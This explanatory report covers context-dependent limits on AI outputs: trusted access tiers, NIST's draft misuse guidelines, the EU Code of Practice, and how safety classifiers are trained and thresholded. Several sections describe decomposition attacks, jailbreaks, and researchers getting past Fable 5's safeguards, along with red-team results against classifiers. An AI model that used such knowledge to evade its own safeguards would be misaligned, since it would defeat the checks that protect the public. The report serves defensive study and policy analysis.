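# Access Tiers and Context-Dependent Limits on Harmful AI Outputs

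## Why the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another

Companies that offer AI language models restrict some of the models' answers. These restrictions can depend on what a person asks, who the person is, and which product the model runs in. Providers consider more than the question because much technical knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, and the wording of a request often doesn't show which of them sent it.

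*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the problem with one question: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher needs the answer because a vaccine has to teach the immune system to spot such features. Someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it needs the same answer, and a student revising for an exam may need it too, so the question alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

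Dual-use information has both legitimate and harmful uses, and it is common in biology. Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who plans to fix the flaws or an intruder who plans to exploit them, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

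A provider facing such a request can over-refuse, withholding an answer from someone with a legitimate purpose, or under-refuse, giving a harmful answer to someone who will misuse it. A system that receives only the text has to treat everyone who asks the question about surface proteins the same way, so it either turns away every vaccine researcher or helps every attacker. Making the policy stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the provider has to learn something about the asker that the question does not contain. Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma, and argues that better defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model past its restrictions) do nothing to solve it. An attacker who asks an ordinary-looking question can get an answer without a jailbreak.

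The difficult requests are those that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. At either extreme, the right response doesn't depend on who is asking. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to help anyone steal credentials, and any provider can explain photosynthesis without knowing where the user works.

The answer about surface proteins is textbook immunology, so on its own it must add almost no marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools and sources already allow. Wybitul is worried about sequences of answers. In a decomposition attack, a person breaks a request that any system would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to escape immune detection, into mundane questions that the system will answer one by one. The question about surface proteins could be one of them. How much the full set of answers helps depends on the model's uplift, which is how much using it improves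 a person's ability to do a task. Anthropic judged that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, and launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but chose over-refusal because misuse could be catastrophic.

### Three sources of context

The easiest way for a model to learn about a user is to guess their profession and purpose from the conversation, using the vocabulary, the earlier questions and whatever the user volunteers. Such a guess is called inferred context, and its weakness is that the user writes all of the evidence. A virologist and an impostor can type the same claim to work on vaccines, so a model that loosens its limits for one will loosen them for the other. A long history of ordinary laboratory questions is harder to fake than a single sentence, but the user still controls it.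 Wybitul points to published attacks that invent a context inside the chat, and to others that make a model less sensitive to context as the conversation goes on.

Users can also withhold information. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relayed a New York Times account of several users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. They had reportedly bypassed geographic restrictions and taken steps to hide the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic acted because the concealment was suspicious, but it could not tell from the conversations whether the users were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

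The product or setting in which a model runs gives a different sort of evidence. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the example of a chatbot meant only for mathematics. A question about viral proteins is out of place there no matter who sends it, and the provider loses little by declining. The same question would be routine in a vaccine laboratory's internal tool. The product's developer fixes the setting, so a user cannot change it by typing. But the setting narrows down who the user might be only as far as the developer controls who has access. This is presumably why Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security professionals, treats internal and external use differently. An approved organisation may use the model on its own code and systems, but must apply again before using it to do security work for customers. As of October 2026, Anthropic was not yet reviewing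 applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

Verified context consists of facts about a user that the provider confirms outside the conversation, such as identity or employer. Wybitul suggests ID checks, institutional affiliations and government-issued certifications, and proposes opening sensitive categories of knowledge only to people with the right credentials. Faking a biosafety certificate is much harder than making a false claim in a chat. But even a genuine certificate only establishes who someone is and what training they have had, and doesn't fully establish their purpose. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations for information about themselves and their proposed uses. A provider can check the information about the organisation against outside records, but must partly take the applicant's word for the proposed use, although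 an applicant who later breaks that word risks their reputation and job.

### The parts of a restriction system

Providers build these kinds of context into a system with several parts, though the details vary by company. The system starts with written rules that separate permitted content from restricted content. People cannot read every message, so a separate, usually smaller model called a safety classifier applies the rules by reading requests or answers and flagging restricted content. Anthropic's rules for its biology classifier are in a document called a constitution, which the company uses to produce the classifier's training data. A harmless request or answer that a classifier flags is called a false positive. Some false positives are mistakes, but others are deliberate, because Anthropic adds a safety margin of content that is very likely benign but close to what the rules restrict.

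When a request is flagged, the system can refuse it outright or pass it to a less capable model as a fallback, so that the user still gets some answer. Other limits come from the main model's own training. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI described training its models to give the general public high-level explanations of dual-use biology while holding back step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. The idea is that only someone with expertise can do much with a high-level explanation.

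A user who keeps running into these limits may be able to apply to a trusted access program, in which a provider vets users and gives those it approves fewer restrictions in a named field. Approval places the user in an access tier, a level of permission that determines which models and safeguards apply. One common benefit is reduced refusals, a setting that blocks fewer of the user's requests but still blocks some. Approval may not turn this setting on automatically. In Daybreak, OpenAI's current cybersecurity program, an approved customer must also switch it on.

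Monitoring runs alongside the other safeguards and continues after approval. OpenAI combines automated detection with human review, suspends accounts for misuse and may notify law enforcement in egregious cases. NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside account of the safeguards around the company's ChatGPT agent, describes much the same layers and adds the ability to patch newly discovered gaps quickly, partly by watching social media for them. It praises the approach but says the real test is how well the protections perform.

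Suppose that an immunologist put the question about surface proteins to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Anthropic's rules at the time allowed biology in an educational context but restricted virology research. If the classifier judged the question educational, Fable 5 answered it. If the classifier judged it dual-use virology, the system sent it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answered instead. Mentioning a laboratory job in the chat might have swayed the classifier, but it would not have proved that the immunologist had one. For a more dependable result, the immunologist would need to go through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to other Claude models with safeguards more permissive of biology. Once the immunologist was approved, different limits would apply to the same question. Monitoring would continue,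 and a long run of follow-ups about defeating antibodies might interest a reviewer, though a single question about them should not.

### From information hazards to trusted access

People worried that true information could do harm long before chatbots existed. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in an idea alone. For example, knowing that a fission reaction can make a bomb may be enough for a capable developer to work out the details.

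Bostrom's attention hazard bears most directly on AI models, since it arises even when the information is already public. An adversary must search a vast number of possible ways to do harm, so anybody who points to the most potent ones shortens the search. A model can therefore do harm by selecting a fact and showing it to someone, even if that fact is available in a library. Bostrom also gives a reason to avoid clumsy restriction. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and by that logic a refusal can be a hint. Bostrom catalogued harms and did not try to weigh them against the benefits of open information.

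OpenAI faced this problem in practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, so it published only a much smaller version. In May, it described two mechanisms in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Staged release meant publishing larger versions one after another, with time to study the effects of each. Partnership-based sharing meant giving the largest versions early to selected groups in AI and security. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would allow time for discussion.

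Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI released the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. A partner institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have helped. The release made GPT-2 an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so OpenAI could no longer treat one user differently from another.

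A developer can avoid that by keeping hold of the model. Shevlane uses the term structured access for arrangements in which a developer lets people use an AI system without handing it over. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. An early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's own computers, so the provider can set limits by user and by application, monitor use, and revise its decisions later. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure instead, because OpenAI chose who would receive the model and when, but kept no control over later use.

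The trusted access programs of 2026 apply this idea to models with far more dangerous abilities than GPT-2's. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was preparing special access for vetted biology institutions, and in February 2026 it began a trusted access pilot for cybersecurity. That spring, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In May, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was widening access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners.

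In June the US government helped decide who could use some new AI models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On June 26 the administration allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use one of the two, Mythos 5, again. The same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. The companies have since expanded their own vetting. In October Anthropic opened three access tiers to applications from security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and its later *Claude Mythos 5.2* is available only to organisations that have passed through the company's verification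 programs.

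## What NIST and other risk-management frameworks recommend

The companies designed their own vetting programs, but before most of those programs opened, the US government had published advice on the subject through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. In January 2025, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The guidelines deal with people who deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They are mainly for developers of large general-purpose models that have dangerous capabilities or could easily acquire them. A model is covered even if safeguards, such as a classifier, keep ordinary users from those capabilities.

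The voluntary guidelines set seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it manages these risks. The institute suggests practices for each objective, but a developer may use others that work as well.

NIST never finished the guidelines. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker, shows NIST still processing them. The AI Safety Institute at NIST wrote the draft partly to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation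 and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI.

The renamed center still publishes voluntary guidance, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). That document covers AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Its definition of an incident excludes anything an attacker directed, so it doesn't replace the misuse guidelines in AI 800-1, which were still a draft in late 2026 and had no direct successor.

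### Marginal risk as the standard

NIST's guidelines apply to marginal risk, so a developer can't call an answer dangerous just because its subject is. The developer has to compare what an attacker could do with and without the model.

The comparison starts with a threat profile, which describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm at the end. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. These estimates have to account for tools the attacker already has and obstacles the model can't remove, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. A state with expert scientists and specialised laboratories may gain little from a chatbot, while a lone actor with little training could gain more but would still need a laboratory.

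The institute gives an example from cybercrime in which a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, total harm is 1.25 times the baseline, and the model's marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. The institute doubts that real effects would be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller, while faster attacks might attract more attackers and make it larger. For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the event's impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes.

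These calculations need a baseline. Many organisations publish figures on the cost of cyberattacks, but there have been few chemical and biological attacks to learn from, so developers assessing those risks depend heavily on expert judgement.

The baseline also includes existing AI models. If two companies release equally capable models a month apart, the second can truthfully report a small marginal risk because attackers already have the first company's model. Each later company can do the same. The institute tells developers to update their estimates as the wider world changes, but the draft doesn't explain how to count risk that several developers create together.

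### From measured risk to a release decision

Practices 5.1 to 5.3 cover the period just before release. Under Practice 5.1, a developer adds safeguards in proportion to the model's misuse risk and gathers evidence that they work before relying on them. One source of evidence is red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The institute says existing safeguards are often "underdeveloped and brittle", since a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it.

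Practice 5.2 covers residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. This depends partly on how many people can use the model and how much access they have. The institute therefore wants developers to record the level of access and the assessed risk for each deployment. A trusted access program seems to count as a separate deployment, because its users and safeguards differ from the public product's.

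Suppose a public model has a million users, ten of whom want to cause harm, and its safeguards stop 99% of attackers, so the expected number of successful attackers is 0.1. The company then opens a trusted tier for 5,000 vetted users, with looser safeguards that stop only half of attackers. If vetting keeps out all ten, the tier adds no risk. If one of them is approved, the tier has an expected 0.5 successful attackers, five times the figure for the whole public product. Testing the public product would not reveal this added risk, because it depends almost entirely on the vetting.

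Under Practice 5.3, a developer whose assessment shows that it cannot manage the risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release, for example by adding safeguards, taking longer to measure the risk, or giving the model to fewer people. NIST also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world. After release, attackers keep learning what the model can do and how to get around its safeguards, so earlier tests may soon understate the risk. The margin should be larger where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. Anthropic applies similar caution to individual answers when it blocks benign biology content close to what its rules restrict, whereas NIST's margin applies to the whole release.

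The institute doesn't say how much residual risk is acceptable. Each developer uses its own risk tolerance, so two companies could follow all three practices, measure the same risk and make opposite decisions.

### Blocking misuse, limiting access and staging a release

Appendix B of the draft lists example mitigations in a table. To block misuse, a developer can run classifiers around the model, with human review where appropriate. When a classifier flags something, the developer can block the request, or modify or otherwise limit the answer, and can also restrict the account of anyone who keeps trying. This wording allows a fallback model as well as refusal.

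A developer can limit access by reserving a model, or only its riskiest versions and features, for "users with lower risk of misuse and contexts that are easier to monitor". This covers both verified users and controlled products. The institute also warns that customers who can fine-tune a model through an API, which means training it further on new data, may be able to weaken its safeguards, for instance by teaching it to refuse less often. An access tier therefore has to specify how users may modify the model as well as what they may ask it.

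NIST suggests releasing a model in stages, either by starting with a limited audience and widening it gradually or by offering the model through an API before publishing its parameters. OpenAI tried the gradual approach with GPT-2 in 2019. The order matters because a developer can't recall parameters that people have downloaded.

Practice 6.4 comes closest to the reduced refusals of today's trusted access programs. The institute suggests giving vetted outside researchers models with fewer safeguards, and asks developers to document how they do it. But this access is only for red-teaming the model after release. The practice is one of a set of protections for people who look for flaws, including a promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith. A virologist who wants help with a vaccine is not doing safety research, so the case for relaxing safeguards for them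 has to rest on other parts of the draft.

The institute acknowledges that mitigations can reduce researcher access, privacy and transparency, and tells developers to weigh drawbacks against benefits when they plan. However, it doesn't ask developers to keep records of over-refusal, so a company could document every safeguard, with proof that it stops attackers, without counting the legitimate users it turned away.

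### Three profiles for chemistry and biology

The draft's most specific advice on access tiers is in section D.3.1, part of an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts capabilities into three profiles by their balance of legitimate and harmful uses, and matches each with stricter checks.

| Profile | Balance of uses | Example tasks | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
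| Mixed dual-use | Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing literature, generating hypotheses, planning experiments | Basic identity verification and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Troubleshooting laboratory work, automating experiments, synthesising or designing agents | Also verification of institutional affiliation, with enhanced monitoring and detection |
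| Predominantly harmful | Very limited legitimate uses | Weaponising an agent, evading the screening of DNA orders | Highly restricted access, robust security, continuous monitoring and comprehensive safeguards |

Harmless requests can fall into any of the three categories. A student who wants a summary of published research on why flu vaccines need updating is asking for a literature review, which falls under mixed dual-use. A technician who uploads a photograph of a failed yeast culture and asks what went wrong needs laboratory troubleshooting, a high-impact capability. The yeast is harmless, but a model that can fix this experiment may also be able to fix a dangerous one. A company that sells synthetic DNA might want help testing whether its own screening catches disguised orders. Evading such screening falls under predominantly harmful, and the only legitimate use the institute recognises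 for it is this kind of red-teaming.

The sorting is rough in places. The most restricted profile includes growing an agent in large quantities, which is listed under weaponisation, though manufacturers of live vaccines also have to grow pathogens. It also includes information about how an agent behaves in different environmental conditions, which hospital cleaners need to know how long a virus survives on a door handle. At the least restricted end, a provider that followed the table literally would check the student's identity before summarising papers about flu vaccines. The institute offers the tiers only as an example and says that each profile "may merit" its controls, so providers can use their own judgement.

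Identity and affiliation checks work best against attackers with few resources. The institute thinks basic API restrictions and user verification can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping unsophisticated people out. But it also tells developers to consider an individual attacker with a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field. Such a person may well work at a real laboratory and so pass both checks.

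Access tiers are one of four safeguards that the section singles out, and the institute expects developers to combine them:

- Developers can improve training by removing material such as viral and toxin data, and by teaching the model to refuse harmful tasks. The model may still work out some of the missing biology from what it learned elsewhere, and legitimate researchers lose the capability along with everyone else.
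- Detecting and blocking misuse matters most for the predominantly harmful profile, where a block inconveniences few legitimate users.
- Tiered access works as in the table above.
- Developers can also work with the suppliers an attacker would need, including DNA synthesis companies, collections that distribute pathogen strains, and laboratories that run experiments by remote order. The institute floats the idea of a cryptographically signed certificate that would travel with an AI-generated design and record where it came from and what the user intended.

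The last of these can catch an attacker who got past every check on the model, because an attacker with all the right answers still needs materials.

Sorting by task is weak against decomposition attacks. The question about viral surface proteins would probably count as mixed dual-use, and so might every other question in such an attack. The institute acknowledges the limits of treating tasks as standalone and suggests that developers may do better to map capabilities along the steps of a possible attack to see where a safeguard would interrupt it. It doesn't do this mapping, and a detailed public version would itself be hazardous.

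The appendix applies to general-purpose models. Specialised tools, such as models that design proteins, raise separate questions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers access to such tools.

### Why the cyber advice is different

The draft's cyber appendix has no equivalent of the three profiles. The institute considers most cyber capabilities dual-use in some sense, and says researchers don't yet understand well enough how defensive uses offset offensive ones. A phishing email can look like ordinary outreach, and an attacker can ask for separate pieces of code that are malicious only in combination. The institute concludes that providers may be unable to stop all such requests without blocking some benign work, so they need measures besides refusals and filters.

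One of those measures is to require accounts and monitor how each is used over time. A pattern of requests provides more evidence than a single request, but the institute expects this to be difficult too, because a security researcher's account may look much like an attacker's.

Access tiers can also give defenders a head start. A developer could offer a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities to verified organisations first, so that they can repair some flaws before attackers get the same help. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 followed this reasoning. This approach is less feasible in biology, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system within weeks. Even in computing, the institute warns against expecting too much from a head start. Organisations are slow to adopt new tools and install fixes, and many old systems can no longer receive fixes.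 Once the developer opens the model to everyone, attackers can use it against systems that defenders haven't fixed.

Occasionally a provider can make an output less useful to attackers without identifying the user. The institute's example is a visible mark on an AI-generated video of a real person. The mark makes the video less convincing in a fraud but leaves many honest uses intact. It's hard to see an equivalent for a working exploit, because it does the same thing whoever runs it.

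Attackers may also be able to break into the provider and steal the model, which would bypass all the API controls a company relies on to manage risk. NIST therefore tells developers to check their security against the attackers in their threat profiles, including nation states where relevant.

### Objections to the first draft

NIST wrote the second draft in response to criticism of the first, which it had published in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), called it an important first step and welcomed its frankness about how hard misuse risk is to measure. The association also objected that the guidelines treated all models alike. An access limit that suits a powerful general-purpose model may be wasted on a weaker one.

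In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the AI Safety Institute to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from context-dependent ones, such as those of chatbots. The developer of a drug-discovery tool presumably has a fair idea of who will use it and for what, while a chatbot gets all kinds of questions from all kinds of people. The center also asked for a mechanism for reporting misuse incidents and for attention to multi-agent AI systems, where misuse could spread from one agent to the next.

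NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added the appendices on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and another on measuring misuse risk. It put more weight on marginal risk and adjusted the guidelines so that developers of open-weight models could apply them proportionately. It also added advice for other companies in the supply chain, including those that build products on someone else's model. The AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

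The changes partly address the complaint about uniformity. Marginal risk gives developers a reason to put lighter controls on weaker models, and the new appendices separate fields that need different treatment. The second draft also adds a practice on reporting misuse incidents, as the Center for Data Innovation had wanted. It addresses context less fully. The institute now says that a product developer's choice of setting and use can change the misuse risk, and that developers can document how capabilities vary between settings. But the three biology profiles classify what a model can do, regardless of where it runs. A provider would have to decide whether laboratory troubleshooting needs the same checks in a school's teaching software as in a general chatbot. The second draft also covers agents that could carry out a cyberattack in many steps, but it has no advice on misuse that passes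 between agents.

### NIST's general AI frameworks

NIST meant AI 800-1 to be used alongside two of its broader documents. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) came out in January 2023 and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It groups risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. It defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and magnitude, and AI 800-1 adopts this definition.

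The mapping function is the most relevant to restricted answers, because it involves working out who will use a system, where and for what purpose. A company following it would notice that a mathematics tutor and a virology assistant need different limits. The framework does not set those limits, because it leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, and it has no scheme for vetting users.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lower barriers to cyberattacks. It cites research in which language models gave little help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provided. Two years later, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant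 uplift. Marginal risk changes with each generation of models, so findings like the profile's need regular retesting.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to the framework, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 2.0. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories, and that organisations using the first version won't need to change much. NIST has added material on generative models and agents and put more emphasis on using risk management to gain AI's benefits. Comments are open until February 8, 2027, and the new version will also be voluntary. Reuters reported that minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under a separate voluntary White House agreement described in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026).

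### The European code and the gap around trusted access

Some of this is law in the European Union. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, including biological ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, begin on August 2, 2026. The safety chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the heaviest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

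Signatories must examine four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must set criteria for what risk they will accept, include a safety margin, and adopt mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples of mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users. Tiered access is therefore one of several permitted ways to meet the duty. The Code is close to AI 800-1 in substance. The main difference is that signatories must report their assessments and serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, whereas a US company can ignore NIST's draft without consequence.

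Even so, the Code gives providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the nonprofit research centre GovAI. Providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. Most evaluations have focused on the standard public version of a model, with less consistent attention to trusted access programs, which may materially change a model's biological risk.

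This is a serious gap, because approved users of such a program face the fewest safeguards. A company could show that its public classifier stops nearly every attack and still know little about what would happen if an attacker obtained an approved account. AI 800-1 had already recommended that developers assess each deployment, and the Code's general requirements allow for such assessments, but neither explains how to test a trusted tier.

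GovAI put evaluating trusted access deployments first among its five priorities. It also wants providers to report how well their safeguards withstand biological misuse, to present uplift results in a standard format, and to decide in advance what they will do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

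## How requests and answers are sorted by danger

NIST's three biology profiles sort what a model can do. A provider also has to sort individual messages while the user waits. Companies use safety classifiers for this, and Anthropic has described in detail how it builds its own, called Constitutional Classifiers.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sorting starts with written rules, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons. The restricted side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic needs both lists because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to flag anything that mentions a chemical.

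A classifier learns from examples, and few real conversations are about making chemical weapons, so Anthropic generates its own examples. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Software produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors to teach the classifier what ordinary use looks like.

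When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules in the constitution and generate new examples. A chemist who can't program can also read the rules and object to them. But the classifier is trained on the examples and never applies the rules directly, so the model that writes the examples determines in practice what a vague rule means.

### Scores and thresholds

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the request and could block it before the main model answered. The other read the answer as the main model wrote it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, this output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

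Each training answer is labeled harmful or harmless. At every token, the classifier makes an estimate p, and the penalty is −log(p) if the full answer is harmful or −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. On a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the total penalty.

Dangerous instructions and a school lesson may begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety. If every token counts equally, training pushes the score for that paragraph towards the middle, and the lesson may be cut off needlessly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in part of the successor system by giving the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word would rarely stop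 an answer.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that stopped the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. A false positive is a harmless request flagged as harmful. For example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. A company more worried about misuse could instead fix the share of attacks it wants to stop and accept the over-refusal that follows.

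According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including the user's own words, files, web search results and stored memories. A harmless question about a long document can trigger a block because of a paragraph the user never noticed.

A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on, whatever its threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

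### Why providers block some harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin, which stops probably harmless requests, protects against the classifiers' mistakes. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that unusual wording lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 lets the request through, while a threshold of 0.5 stops it. The lower threshold also stops a programmer's innocent question that scores 0.55.

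The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow set of requests or shift the classifier's judgement slightly, so the attacker gets an answer from the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a larger margin than on any earlier model. Three days later, the US government issued a directive that led the company to take the model offline. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By the company's account, the researchers had reached only the margin.

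Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The episode shows a weakness of the margin as a public safeguard, because people outside the company can see only that a block failed and can't easily tell whether the content behind it was dangerous.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily an attacker could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other features. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone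 else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### How the first classifiers performed

Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to beat it. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively participated. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong.

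The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed until the team found that, because of a software error, the system had kept sending text after the classifier flagged it.

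The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. The team then built a more practical version on a smaller model, with rules about chemical weapons only. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

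These two sets of results describe different systems. People attacked the version that refused nearly half of all requests, while the automated attacks targeted the version that a company could deploy. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the classifiers would have inconvenienced a chemist much more than the average user.

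Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to connect the results to real harm. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is false for a universal jailbreak because a method that works on one step will probably work on the next. Anthropic later said that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

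Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave American and British government teams early versions of its classifiers, along with internal documents and live classifier scores. The teams found weaknesses before and after deployment, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards, because patching that flaw alone would have left similar ones open. The teams' success shows that a bounty with no winners is limited evidence of safety, but not that the public could have done the same, because such testers know far more than an ordinary attacker would.

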